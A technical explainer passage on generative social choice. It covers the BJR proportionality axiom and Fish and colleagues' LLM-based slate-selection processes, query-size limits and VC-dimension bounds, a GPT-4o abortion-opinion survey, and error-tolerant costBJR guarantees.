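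In the example, the slate of A and C violates the stronger axiom, but the slate of A and B satisfies it. With A and B, participants 1 and 3 would have B, and participants 2 and 4 would have A. The utilities become 5, 4, 3 and 0, so participants 1 and 3 gain while participant 4 loses. Both slates satisfy BJR.

In other cases, no slate satisfies the stronger axiom. Fish and colleagues prove this with six participants and three places, so two people are again enough to block. The participants form two groups of three, and neither group likes anything that the other likes. In one group, Ana, Ben and Cara have these utilities:

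| Participant | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other group has the same pattern of utilities for three other statements. With only three places, at least one group gets no more than one of its statements. Suppose Ana's group gets only P. Ben then has a utility of at most 1 and Cara has 0, and both would prefer Q, which gives them 2 and 1. If the group gets Q instead, Ana and Cara both prefer R. If it gets R, Ana and Ben both prefer P. The objections run in a circle, like the majorities in the example of the busy road, so for every possible slate there is a pair of people who can block it.

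The threshold in BJR prevents this cycle. If the slate includes P and matches Ana and Ben to it, Ben would go from 1 to 2 with Q and Cara would go from 0 to 1. No threshold lies in both ranges, so Ben and Cara can't block the slate. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia add that it is NP-hard even to determine whether a particular case has a slate that satisfies the stronger axiom, which means no known method does this quickly in every case.

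BJR is weak enough that some slate always satisfies it. Suppose 60 participants rate statements from 0 to 6 and the slate has five places, so a blocking coalition needs twelve people. Ten participants rate the statement assigned to them 0, ten rate theirs 1, and so on up to 5. Everyone would rate another statement, x, exactly one level higher. All 60 people would prefer x, but for any given threshold, only ten rate their assigned statement below it and x at or above it, so no coalition is large enough to block.

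Process 1 would not return that slate if its queries were exact. If all twelve people matched to a statement preferred x, x would have had a higher twelfth-highest utility than their statement in the round that picked it, and GEN would have returned x instead. So Process 1 provides somewhat more protection than BJR alone requires.

### BJR, JR and extended justified representation

On approval ballots, every slate that satisfies BJR also satisfies JR. If n/k people all approve some statement but approve nothing on the slate, none of them can be matched to a statement she approves, so they can block at threshold 1. Without the equal-shares requirement, the two axioms would be the same, because each participant could be matched to her favourite statement on the slate.

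Extended justified representation is also stronger than JR, but neither it nor BJR implies the other. Suppose four participants all approve statements x and y, and the slate has two places. The slate instead contains v, which only participants 1 and 2 approve, and w, which only participants 3 and 4 approve. This slate satisfies BJR because everyone has a statement she approves, but it violates extended justified representation. The four participants are a large enough group for two places and agree on two statements, so at least one of them should approve two statements on the slate, but each approves only one.

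A slate can satisfy extended justified representation and still be blocked when each statement must represent an equal number of people. Fish and colleagues give an example with eight participants and four places. Participants 1 to 4 all approve statement v, and participant 1 also approves v′. Participants 5 to 8 all approve w, and participant 5 also approves w′. Every pair of participants also has a statement that only the two of them approve. The slate v, v′, w, w′ satisfies extended justified representation, and everyone approves something on it. But each statement has to represent two people, and only one person approves v′ and only one approves w′. So at least one person matched to v′ doesn't approve it, and at least one matched to w′ doesn't approve it. These two people can block the slate because there is another statement they both approve.

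Participants 2, 3 and 4 all agree with v, which is on the slate, so they would have no complaint if they only wanted to see their view there. The argument for BJR is that the number of places given to a view should also reflect how common it is. This slate gives a quarter of its places to v′, which only one person in eight approves.

Choosing BJR alone does not give a designer both kinds of protection. However, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia show that, under some further assumptions, a version of BJR for statements of different lengths implies a variant of extended justified representation.

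### A guarantee against statements nobody has written

In the proof of Theorem 2, x can be any statement in the universe, including one that no participant submitted and no model wrote. The proof doesn't depend on what x says, because GEN's answer scores at least as high as x on the measure that GEN maximises. The guarantee therefore holds against infinitely many statements, even though the procedure reads only k of them.

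The guarantee covers objections based on every statement in the universe only because the theorem assumes that GEN finds the best one. If GEN found only the best statement on a shorter list, the same proof would rule out only objections based on statements from that list.

Suppose the four-participant example also includes a bland statement D, which participants 3 and 4 rate 1 and the others rate 0. An exact GEN still returns C in the second round, because participants 3 and 4 both rate it 2. A model that fails to generate C might return D instead, making the slate A and D. Participants 3 and 4 could block this slate with C at threshold 2, but a check against only the statements already written would miss this, as with the library's reading room.

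The assumption that a model can answer GEN exactly is demanding. The model would have to consider the views of everyone still in S, which may be more text than it can read at once, and then find the best possible wording for the right subset of them. Chooi and colleagues note that this is much harder to implement than their own generative query, which only draws a random statement from a fixed source.

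## When the model can read only some of the participants

Process 1 makes only k generative queries, but the first one covers every participant. Its prompt must include enough information about each of them for the model to predict how they would respond to a statement that nobody has written yet, so the prompt grows in proportion to the number of participants. Discriminative queries stay short because each one concerns a single participant.

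A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Fish and colleagues at first worked with a window of 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They summarised each person's survey answers so that 100 people's answers would fit, which leaves at most 320 tokens per person. At that rate, a consultation with 100,000 participants would need 32 million tokens.

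They therefore asked what a process can guarantee if each generative query may include at most t participants. The process may choose different participants each time and make any number of discriminative queries. The answer depends mainly on how t compares with n/k, the size of the smallest coalition that can claim a place on the slate.

### Queries smaller than a coalition

If t is (n/k)(1 − 1/k), no process can guarantee BJR, or even JR, however many queries it makes (Proposition 3). For example, with 100 participants and five places, a coalition needs 20 people and t is 16.

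To prove this, suppose that all 100 participants approve one popular statement, and that for every set of up to 16 people there is a narrow statement that they all approve and nobody else does. A query about any such set can correctly return its narrow statement, so the popular statement may never come up. A slate of five narrow statements satisfies at most 5 × 16 = 80 people. At least 20 others approve nothing on the slate, although they all approve the popular statement, so the slate fails JR. Discriminative queries can't help, because they only rate statements that the process already has.

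In this example, the query always breaks the tie between a narrow statement and the popular one in favor of the narrow one. The result for BJR doesn't depend on how ties are broken. If people rated their narrow statements 2 and the popular one 1, an exact query would have to return a narrow statement, and the 20 people left out could still block the slate at threshold 1.

By Proposition 4, queries about n/k people (rounded up) are large enough to guarantee BJR, but the process may need exponentially many of them. With 100 people and k = 5, Process 1 first looks for the statement with the greatest 20th-highest rating. A query about the 20 people who rate that statement highest would return a statement at least as good. Those 20 people aren't known in advance, so the process queries every set of 20 and compares the answers using discriminative queries. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ such sets, so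 at a thousand queries a second, the first round would take about 17 billion years.

### Popular statements that stay hidden

Theorem 5 shows that the number of queries needed to guarantee JR must grow exponentially with the number of participants, n, even when each query can include a fixed share of them. If each generative query can include n/8 participants, no process can guarantee JR with fewer than (2/k)e^(n/(12k)) queries. For k = 5, this is about 2 queries when n = 100 and about 7 million when n = 1,000.

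Those two figures show how fast the bound grows, but for five places Proposition 3 is stronger. An eighth of the group is less than the 16 per cent that Proposition 3 rules out, however many queries are made. Theorem 5 adds something only for slates with seven or more places. With 2,000 participants and ten places, for example, a query may include 250 people, which is more than the 200 needed to claim a place, but the process would still need about 3.5 million queries.

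The proof again hides popular statements among narrow ones. In the example with 2,000 participants, it divides them at random into five camps of about 400, and each camp has a popular statement that all its members approve and nobody else does. Every set of 100 people also has narrow statements that only they approve. A query about 250 people includes about 50 from each camp, so a popular statement satisfies about 50 of the 250, while a narrow one can satisfy 100.

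The query returns a popular statement only if more than 100 of the 250 people come from the same camp. For any one camp, the probability is at most e^(−n/(12k)), or about one in 17 million. With five camps, a process that makes fewer than about 3.5 million queries may never get a popular statement. Its slate of ten narrow statements then satisfies at most 1,000 people. At least 1,000 others are spread over the five camps, so at least one camp has 200 or more of them, enough to claim a place for its popular statement.

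### Measuring how complicated opinions are

Fish and colleagues call these examples contrived because the examples need a separate statement for practically every set of people, however little those people have in common. Real opinions presumably have more structure. To measure that structure, Fish and colleagues use the VC dimension, which in learning theory describes how complicated a set of yes-or-no classifications can be.

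A statement space consists of the universe of statements and the utility functions that participants might have. Its VC dimension is the largest number d for which some d possible participants can be split in every way. That is, for every subset of the d people, there is a statement and a threshold such that everyone in the subset rates the statement at or above the threshold and the rest rate it below.

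For example, suppose opinions are points on a flat map and people rate a statement higher the closer it is to them. The people who rate it above a given threshold are those inside a circle around it. If three people are at the corners of a triangle, a circle can pick out any one, any two or all three. If four people are at the corners of a square, no circle contains two opposite corners without also containing another corner. Every other arrangement of four people also has some subset that no circle can pick out, so the VC dimension is 3. If opinions vary along three axes, such as social, fiscal and religious views, the circles become spheres and the VC dimension is 4.

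In the example for Proposition 3, statements can split any 16 participants in every possible way, so the dimension is at least 16, and it grows with the size of the group. Fish and colleagues think a very large dimension is unlikely in practice. It would mean, for instance, that there are statements that people at both extremes support and people in the middle reject. Such statements exist. For example, people who think a compromise goes too far and people who think it doesn't go far enough may both want to scrap it. But a few such statements would raise the dimension only a little.

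### Process 2: reading a random sample

Process 2 is a version of Process 1 that gives the generative query a random sample of participants. With five places, it works like this:

1. Draw a new random sample from all the participants, and keep only the people in it who don't yet have a statement.
2. Use a generative query to find the statement that best suits some of these people, enough to make up 19 per cent of the original sample. If too few people are left, use any statement.
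3. Use discriminative queries to find how highly each participant without a statement rates the new one. Match it to those who rate it highest, up to 18 per cent of all participants.
4. Repeat until the slate has five statements, then divide the remaining 10 per cent of participants among them so that each represents a fifth of the group.

Process 2 satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ if its queries are exact and the sample size is a large enough constant times k⁴(d + log(k/δ)) (Theorem 6). The number of participants, n, doesn't appear in this expression.

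The percentages include a margin for sampling error. A large enough sample gives a good estimate of how many people support one particular statement, but with infinitely many statements, chance could make some look much more popular than they are. If the VC dimension is finite, then with high probability the share of supporters in a large enough sample is within one percentage point of the true share for every statement and every threshold at once.

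The rest of the proof is the same as for Process 1, with these margins added. A blocking coalition needs 20 per cent of participants, and only 10 per cent are left at the end, so some round must match one of its members. In the first such round, at least 19 per cent of the sample rate the coalition's statement at or above its threshold, so the query returns a statement that does at least as well. At least 18 per cent of all participants then rate the returned statement that highly. They include everyone Process 2 matches to it in that round, and therefore the coalition's member.

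Researchers use similar sampling arguments for other outcomes. Chooi and Gölz bound the number of samples needed to find a single statement, and *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) estimates from a sample how many people would reject a lottery over a fixed list of options.

### How large the sample has to be

For five places, a VC dimension of 4 and a failure probability of one in a million, the expression is 625 × (4 + 15.4), or about 12,000 people. The theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. Even if the constant were 1, Process 2 as written in the proof would use everyone in a group of up to about 24,000 people, because it samples only when the group is more than twice the sample size. The theorem is therefore relevant to national consultations but not to small panels, such as one of 100 people.

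The constant is probably much larger than 1. With these values, the inequalities in the proof give a sample of more than 17 million people, though the proof isn't designed to keep the constant small. The VC dimension could also be higher. Fish and colleagues give a crude upper limit based only on the number of possible word sequences, which is about 1,000 for 50-word statements. At that limit, the expression comes to about 630,000 before multiplying by the constant. So the theorem shows that a fixed sample size works for populations of any size, but it doesn't give designers a practical number.

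Process 2 still makes discriminative queries about every participant. With a million participants and five places, it needs about 3.2 million queries, although each is short and many can run at once.

### Do longer context windows solve the problem?

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o's context window of 128,000 tokens as an example of the limit. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. At 320 tokens per person, that window fits about 3,000 people. This is enough for a panel of 100, but even the 12,000 people in the calculation above would need almost four million tokens.

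Even if the text fits into the window, the model still has to use it well. Models have become very good at finding a particular passage in a long text. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 96.3 per cent on one such test with inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A generative query is harder, because the model has to compare everyone's views to find a fifth of the group who could agree.

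*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this ability by giving models long lists of short texts and asking questions that depend on the whole list, such as which category is most common. Most models scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens. They could classify individual texts, but had trouble finding the relevant ones and combining the results. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) says that frontier models have largely saturated RULER, an older long-context benchmark, but not yet Oolong's synthetic tasks.

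A generative query also requires the model to rule out every better answer. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, asked models to find a run of words that met certain conditions in a list of about 128,000 tokens, and then to find all such runs. Each list contained only one such run, so the correct answer was the same. Most models became much less accurate when asked for all runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved.

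Results on actual opinions are also mixed. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand long online discussions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 per cent, or 66.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise opinions from a collection of 3,000 and found that they tended to under-represent minority views. An automated judge scored the summaries, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). The order of the opinions also affected the summaries. A process with this flaw violates anonymity, because two participants could change the result by swapping places in the prompt.

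These tests used older models than GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the best models can now do. Length limits no longer stop a model from reading all 100 participants in a panel, but it is still uncertain whether the model can find the best statement for 20 of them. Giving the model fewer people at a time might help, since *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs reduced performance even when models retrieved all the relevant information. But small samples can miss small coalitions. A random sample of 30 of the 100 participants would include six members of a 20-person coalition on average, and could easily include only three or four.

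### When participants read only some of the statements

Online platforms have the opposite problem, because participants rarely vote on every statement. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan, people submitted 197 comments, and participants voted on fewer than 11 of them on average. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose a slate that satisfies JR from such partial votes.

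Suppose the slate has two places, half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve statements 2 and 3. JR requires statement 1 to be on the slate, but all three statements have 50 per cent support, so the platform can't tell from the totals which one is required. It has to ask some participants about two of the three statements each. If it chooses its questions in advance and there are many statements, it will probably miss the right pairs. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some slate sizes, the number of questions must grow at least as fast as m¹¹, where m is the number of statements. Doubling m then multiplies the number of questions by about 2,000.

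The platform can do far better if it uses earlier votes to decide which statements to show next. If each question goes to one randomly chosen participant, the number needed is at most proportional to mk⁶ log k log m. However, early voters then influence what later ones see. As with the VC dimension, assuming more structure makes the problem easier. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) assumes that each participant approves the statements within some interval on a line, and lets the platform ask whether everything she approves lies within a given range. Its method then achieves proportional representation with probability 1.

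## The abortion survey: how well a model met the assumptions

Theorem 2 guarantees a slate that satisfies BJR only if both queries return exact answers. To see how close a real model comes, Fish and colleagues ran Process 1 on abortion policy with OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024. One group of 100 US residents explained their views, and the model wrote a slate of five statements from their answers. A second group of 100 then rated how well the statements captured their own views. The figures in the paper's first version, from 2023, come from a different pilot, about chatbot personalisation.

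### What the participants provided

Fish and colleagues recruited both groups through Prolific, an online survey platform, and balanced them by gender and 2020 presidential vote. They recruited 110 people for each survey so that they could discard careless answers and those that a chatbot had evidently written, such as one containing a notice that the writer had reached the limit of GPT-4o's free plan.

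The first group answered four open-ended questions, such as where their beliefs came from and which situations they found unclear, then summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated five example statements, which GPT-4o had written without seeing their answers, and explained each rating. Most took around half an hour, and the longest response was 1,324 words.

The rating scale had seven levels, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The midpoint, 3, meant "well", and 5 meant "excellently". More than half of the levels were favourable, which let participants distinguish a statement they broadly agreed with from one that matched their view in detail. Fish and colleagues treat these ratings as the utilities in the theorem.

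### Predicting a rating

For the discriminative query, GPT-4o receives a participant's free-text answers, her ratings of other statements, and her reasons for those ratings. It then predicts which rating she would most likely give a new statement. Her earlier ratings help it estimate how generously she uses the scale.

The model answers with one of seven digits, but the query returns the average of all seven, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the probabilities are 0.3 for a 4, 0.5 for a 5 and 0.2 for a 6, the query returns 4.9. Such averages rarely tie, which helps when Process 1 has to pick the 20 people who rate a statement highest.

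Fish and colleagues tested the predictions by hiding each participant's five ratings one at a time and having the model predict the hidden rating from everything else. The average error over the 500 predictions was 0.93 levels.

For Process 1, though, the order of the ratings matters more than their size, so predictions that are all a full level too high would do no harm. If two people's true ratings are 3 and 4 and the model predicts 3.6 and 3.4, the average error is only 0.6, but the order is reversed, so Process 1 would match the wrong person to the statement first.

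Fish and colleagues therefore compared pairs of predictions for which the true ratings differed. The model put 86.7 per cent of these pairs in the right order, whereas predicting the same number every time would score 50 per cent. The model rarely misordered pairs whose true ratings were more than one level apart.

The model's accuracy was similar for two people's ratings of the same statement (83.3 per cent) and for one person's ratings of two statements (87.4 per cent). It therefore picked up how particular people respond to particular statements, and wasn't just recognising which statements are popular or which participants rate everything highly, which could be enough to do fairly well on this test.

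The 83.3 per cent figure is the most relevant to the step in which Process 1 decides whom to match to a new statement, because that step compares people's ratings of one statement. The model puts about one such pair in six in the wrong order, and Theorem 2 does not account for these errors. The figures are also averages over five statements in the same format, and they don't show whether the errors fall mainly on people with one kind of view. Fish and colleagues say that researchers need to study the model's biases against particular groups and viewpoints before anyone uses the process for high-stakes decisions.

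### Why one prompt was not enough

The generative query proved harder. Fish and colleagues first gave GPT-4o summaries of the participants' views in a single prompt and asked it for the statement whose r-th highest rating would be greatest. The model didn't maximise this objective well, and its statements changed too little when r changed.

The query involves choosing r people who could agree and then writing a statement for them. When Fish and colleagues asked for these as separate steps within one prompt, GPT-4o had trouble choosing the people but wrote well for a given group. They kept the model for the writing and used clustering to choose the people:

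1. GPT-4o summarises each participant's free-text answers, mostly as bullet points.
2. The program draws 50 of these points at random, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 7 how well each one fits each participant. Every participant now has a list of 50 numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm puts people with similar numbers together. In the first round, it divides the 100 participants into five groups of 20. In the second, it divides the remaining 80 into four groups, and so on.
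4. Each round also adds two groups of five and two groups of ten, made up of a random participant and the people most similar to her. Small groups should agree on more, so their statements can be more specific.
5. GPT-4o writes a statement for each group, with the aim of satisfying its least satisfied member. The prompt has it list the common themes and disagreements first, leave out whatever the group can't agree on, and write in the voice of one imaginary person.
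6. The discriminative query predicts how all remaining participants would rate each draft. The draft with the greatest 20th-highest predicted rating goes on the slate. Unused drafts from earlier rounds can also win.

The model reads one participant at a time when it rates the 50 points and at most 20 participants when it writes, which avoids much of the difficulty with long inputs. But the five rounds produce at most 35 drafts (9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5), whereas the query in the theorem returns the best of all possible statements.

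### How good the drafts were

Nobody can compute the best possible statement, so Fish and colleagues compared the model's drafts with statements that participants had written. They drew 1,000 random groups of four people, had GPT-4o write statements for each group, and used the discriminative query to predict the members' ratings.

The predictions ranked a random draft above a random other member's statement 74.5 per cent of the time. On the least satisfied member's rating, which the writing prompt is meant to maximise, one draft beat all four members' statements in 61.1 per cent of groups, and the best of four drafts did so in 79.0 per cent. If the model wrote no better than the participants, one draft would win a fifth of the time, and the best of four would win half the time, because the model would have written four of the eight statements. Generating several drafts therefore accounts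 for some, but not all, of the 79 per cent.

Another experiment imitated the second round of Process 1. Fish and colleagues drew 80 of the 100 participants at random and looked for a statement that at least 20 of them would rate highly. In about half of the 50 trials, a single draft written for ten similar people had a 20th-highest predicted rating close to the maximum. Some single drafts did poorly, but the best of four drafts almost always came close to the maximum.

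All of these results rely on predicted ratings. The 100 people whose answers were used to write the drafts never saw the drafts, so their real ratings are unknown. The predictions may be too optimistic about the winning drafts. If several drafts are equally good and the predictions contain random errors, the highest-scoring draft will tend to be one that the model overrates. The accuracy test with the five example statements doesn't measure this effect, because those statements weren't chosen for their high predicted ratings.

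### The slate of five

Three of the five statements on the slate are nearly the same. As a rough check of whether this is proportional, Fish and colleagues counted each original participant toward the example statement that participant had rated highest, splitting the count between statements when there was a tie. They then compared the totals with the slate.

| Position | Places on the slate | Participants closest to it |
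|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal, and the decision is the woman's | 3 | 59.7 |
| It should be illegal in most or all cases | 1 | 15.0 |
| It should be legal in cases such as rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 1 | 17.0 |
| It should be legal in the first trimester and restricted afterwards | 0 | 8.3 |

Each place represents 20 people, so three places for about 60 people is almost exactly proportional. The eight or so people in the last row are too few to claim a place on their own. The ratings of their preferred statement also correlated only weakly with those of the other statements, which suggests that they don't belong to a larger group that could claim one.

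For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers in one prompt and asked it to write five statements directly. That slate covers more positions, including a ban in all cases and a limit after the first or second trimester, but only two of the five statements are clearly pro-choice.

### What the second group thought

The second group rated all ten statements, in random order. For each slate, Fish and colleagues then matched 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

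| | Process 1's slate | Single-prompt slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People who felt "exceptionally" represented | 54 | 50 |
| People who felt "excellently" represented | 30 | 28 |
| People who felt less than "well" represented | 1 | 3 |

With Process 1, 84 of the 100 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. The average rating across all ten statements, without matching, was only 2.74, but much of the difference comes from pairing people with statements they had already rated highly, which would help any varied slate. The single-prompt slate is a fairer comparison, and it did almost as well, with 78 people giving their matched statement one of the top two ratings. Revel and Pénigaud also point out that participants liked the two slates about equally, and ask whether simpler methods might be enough.

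The result shows that five short statements can closely capture most people's views on abortion, including those of people whose answers the model was never given. It is weaker evidence that Process 1 would do as well on other topics. Abortion is a familiar issue on which many people hold settled views, and a model's training data probably includes many versions of each position, so a less familiar issue, such as a local planning dispute, could be harder.

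### Satisfaction and BJR

A slate can have very high ratings and still fail BJR. Suppose 80 people rate their matched statements 6, and the other 20 rate theirs 5 but would all rate the same alternative statement 6. The average rating is 5.8, but those 20 people are a large enough group to block the slate.

The survey's ratings do rule out some violations, however. With Process 1's slate, only 16 people rated their matched statement below 5. A blocking coalition needs 20, so no statement, written or unwritten, could block this matching at a threshold of 5 or lower. A block is still possible at the top threshold of 6, because 46 people rated their statement below 6, and 20 of them could block if they would all rate some other statement "exceptionally". With the single-prompt slate, 22 people rated their matched statement below 5, so the ratings don't rule out a block at a threshold of 5 either.

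Fish and colleagues looked for such coalitions, but only with the statements they had ratings for, so they tested each slate against just the five statements on the other. The largest coalition against Process 1's slate had five members, who preferred the statement calling for a ban in all cases. The largest against the single-prompt slate had nine, who preferred one of the pro-choice statements. Both coalitions are well below 20 members, but the ten statements are a tiny part of the universe, and nobody wrote any of them specifically to attract people dissatisfied with a slate.

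This check also tests a different group from the one the theorem concerns, which is the participants whose answers the process uses. Here those are the first 100 people, who never rated the slate. The second group's ratings are indirect evidence about the first group, and the strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two groups are.

### Do newer models predict people better?

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might choose the 20 people itself, without clustering. No one appears to have published a rerun of the survey with a newer model. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's 2025 sequel evaluated its slates with model-predicted ratings, so it does not supply the missing human ratings. The survey responses are public, so anyone could repeat the prediction test, although newer models may have seen the answers in training.

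The closest recent evidence comes from *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI interviewer talked to more than 90 people for about 45 minutes each. GPT-4.1 then read the transcripts and predicted how strongly each person would support three workplace policies, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The predictions were 82 per cent accurate on average when compared with the positions people had stated beforehand. This figure isn't comparable with the 86.7 per cent for GPT-4o, which measures how often pairs of ratings come out in the right order. The task was also easier in one respect, because the interviewer had asked about the same policy areas, whereas a process that writes new statements requires predictions about wording that nobody has discussed with the participants.

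Predictions of that kind may be less reliable. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites a study by Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned a language model on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The model predicted individuals' missing answers well, but did worse on questions never included in the survey.

Models also need more information about a person than her demographic group. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared survey respondents with personas, characters that a model plays from a short profile. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 3.7 to 7.6 per cent of the time. Two personas did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time when played by GPT-6-sol, and 51 to 93 per cent when played by the older GPT-4.1-mini.

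Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's own words and ratings, so these numbers don't apply directly to their survey. But when a participant writes only a sentence or two, the model has little information besides what people like her usually think. If it relies on that, it will make groups look more united than they are, and Process 1 could give a place to a coalition that exists only in the predictions.

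### Predicting agreement is not the same as getting it

Revel and Pénigaud argue that a collective statement gets its legitimacy from people who read it, think about it, and accept or reject it as their own. Even a correct prediction that someone would rate a statement 6 does not mean that the person has done any of this, so better predictions would not remove this objection to using predicted ratings. Revel and Pénigaud also contrast prediction with voting, in which people decide for themselves how to turn their preferences into a ballot. When a model assigns the ratings in a way that nobody can easily interpret, participants may be unable to give informed consent to the result.

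They also doubt that a table of ratings can adequately represent a debate, since it leaves out people's reasons and experiences. But they accept that using a table has an advantage over asking a model for a summary, because people can examine the table to find out why the process chose a particular statement.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how the predictions are used. If they only help decide which drafts people see, they replace an editor's guesswork, and people can still reject the drafts. In the abortion survey, the people who accepted or rejected the slate were not the people whose opinions it was based on. The Habermas Machine does better because the group's own members rank the final candidates. Fish and colleagues could have come closer to this by sending the slate back to the first 100 participants, which would also have shown how accurate the predictions were for the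 statements in the slate.

Fulay and colleagues let people object earlier. Interviewees who used the study's visualisation could see where the model had placed them on a scale of support, read and hear the parts of their interview that others would see, and correct the placement if they disagreed. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on the finished slate alongside statements written by other participants, and that organisers adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation of BJR.

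## Guarantees that allow for model error and limited length

In the abortion survey, GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by almost one level on average, and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee if any answer is wrong. In their 2025 follow-up paper, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia prove a guarantee that weakens gradually as the answers get worse. They also let statements differ in length, so an organiser can ask for a slate of at most 160 words without fixing the number of statements in advance.

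### A budget of words

The statements in a slate may total at most B words. With n participants, each person in effect controls B/n words. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so a ten-word statement needs five supporters and a 40-word statement needs 20. Participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, works in much the same way.

The generative query also changes. In Process 1, it fixed the number of people and looked for the highest rating they could all give. The new version, GEN(S, ℓ, x), fixes the rating ℓ and returns the statement of at most x words that the most people in S would rate ℓ or higher.

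Both queries can now make mistakes, and four parameters limit how large these can be.

| Parameter | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β | The error in a predicted rating | If β = 1 and a participant would rate a statement 4, DISC can return anything from 3 to 5. |
| γ | The share of possible supporters that GEN finds | If γ = 0.8 and the best statement has 20 supporters, GEN returns one with at least 16. |
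| δ | How far the supporters' ratings fall below the requested level | If δ = 1, a request for a statement that people rate 5 can produce one that they rate 4. |
| μ | The share of the permitted length that GEN searches properly | If μ = 0.5 and the limit is 40 words, GEN only has to match the best statement of up to 20 words. |

The last three parameters combine into one condition. The number of people in S who rate GEN's statement at ℓ − δ or higher must be at least γ times the number who would rate the best statement of up to μx words (rounded up) at ℓ or higher. Exact queries have β = δ = 0 and γ = μ = 1. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia included μ because GPT-4o often wrote fewer words than it was allowed, as if its word limit were lower.

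The limit β has to hold for every participant and every statement in the universe, and the condition on GEN has to hold for every set of participants, every rating level and every length.

### BJR with some slack

The axiom is a version of BJR with two allowances, b and d. A slate W satisfies (b, d)-costBJR if there is a balanced matching ω for which no coalition T, statement x and threshold θ meet all three of these conditions:

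- |T| ≥ d × ⌈c(x) × n/B⌉, where c(x) is the length of x,
- uᵢ(x) ≥ θ for every i in T, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ − b for every i in T.

A matching is balanced if each statement represents a number of people in proportion to its length, rounded up or down. Under the allowances d and b, a coalition's objection counts only if the coalition is at least d times as large as it would otherwise need to be and the statements matched to its members fall more than b levels below the threshold. With b = 0 and d = 1 there is no slack, and the axiom is BJR with word lengths.

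In the earlier example, nine people hold opinion X and one holds the opposite. With a budget of 100 words, a ten-word statement can represent only one of the ten people under costBJR. Statements for X must therefore take up 90 words, in one long statement or several shorter ones.

Accounting for word length also partly addresses the complaint that BJR matches each person to only one statement, because a coalition that wants two things can ask for a longer statement that includes both. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia prove that costBJR implies a form of extended justified representation if any two statements can be joined into one that everyone rates at least as high as the sum of their ratings for the two. That assumption can't always hold on a rating scale with a maximum, because if someone rates two statements 4 out of 6, she can't rate the combined statement 8.

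### How the algorithm spends the budget

Algorithm 1 looks for enthusiastic support first and gradually lowers its standards:

1. Let S contain all participants, start with an empty slate, and set ℓ to the highest rating.
2. Choose a length x that still fits the budget, and ask GEN for statements of at most x words for the people in S.
3. Use DISC to count how many people in S would rate each of these statements at ℓ or higher, and keep the one with the most supporters.
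4. If it has enough supporters to pay for its length, add it to the slate. Match it to as many people as it can represent, choosing those who rate it highest, remove them from S, and try the same length again. Otherwise, move on to another length.
5. When no lengths are left to try, lower ℓ by one level and go back to step 2. Stop when everyone has a statement.

The process always reaches everyone, because at the lowest level any statement counts as supported.

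The fast variant queries GEN only about the current level ℓ and skips lengths that make no difference. With two words per person, a 13-word statement needs seven people, just as a 14-word one does, so the process only has to try even lengths. The complex variant tries every length from 1 to B and queries GEN about ℓ and all higher levels. For 80 participants, 160 words and a six-level scale, the fast variant covers 80 × 6 = 480 combinations of length and level. The complex variant can need 160 × 21 = 3,360 generative queries, not counting repeats after a statement joins the slate.

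If DISC is exact and GEN's only error is missing some supporters, the fast variant satisfies (0, 1/γ)-costBJR (Theorem 3.1). This is the exact guarantee when γ = 1.

Errors in the predicted ratings can make the fast variant fail badly. Suppose DISC always underestimates by one level. When ℓ is 5, GEN may return a statement that people rate exactly 5, but DISC predicts 4 and the process rejects it. The same can happen at each lower level, so everyone may end up with a statement they rate 1. The complex variant avoids this because it still queries GEN for statements that people would rate 5 when it accepts a predicted rating of 4.

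### What each error costs

If discriminative queries are β-accurate and generative queries are (γ, δ, μ)-accurate, the complex variant satisfies (b, d)-costBJR with b = 2β + δ and d = 1/(γμ) (Theorem 3.2). Misjudged ratings therefore increase b, while missed supporters and unused length increase d.

Suppose 80 people share 160 words and rate statements from 1 to 6, with β = δ = 1 and γ = μ = 0.8. Then b = 3 and d = 1/0.64, or about 1.56. With exact queries, 20 people could claim a 40-word statement, but with these approximate queries the guarantee covers only coalitions of at least 32.

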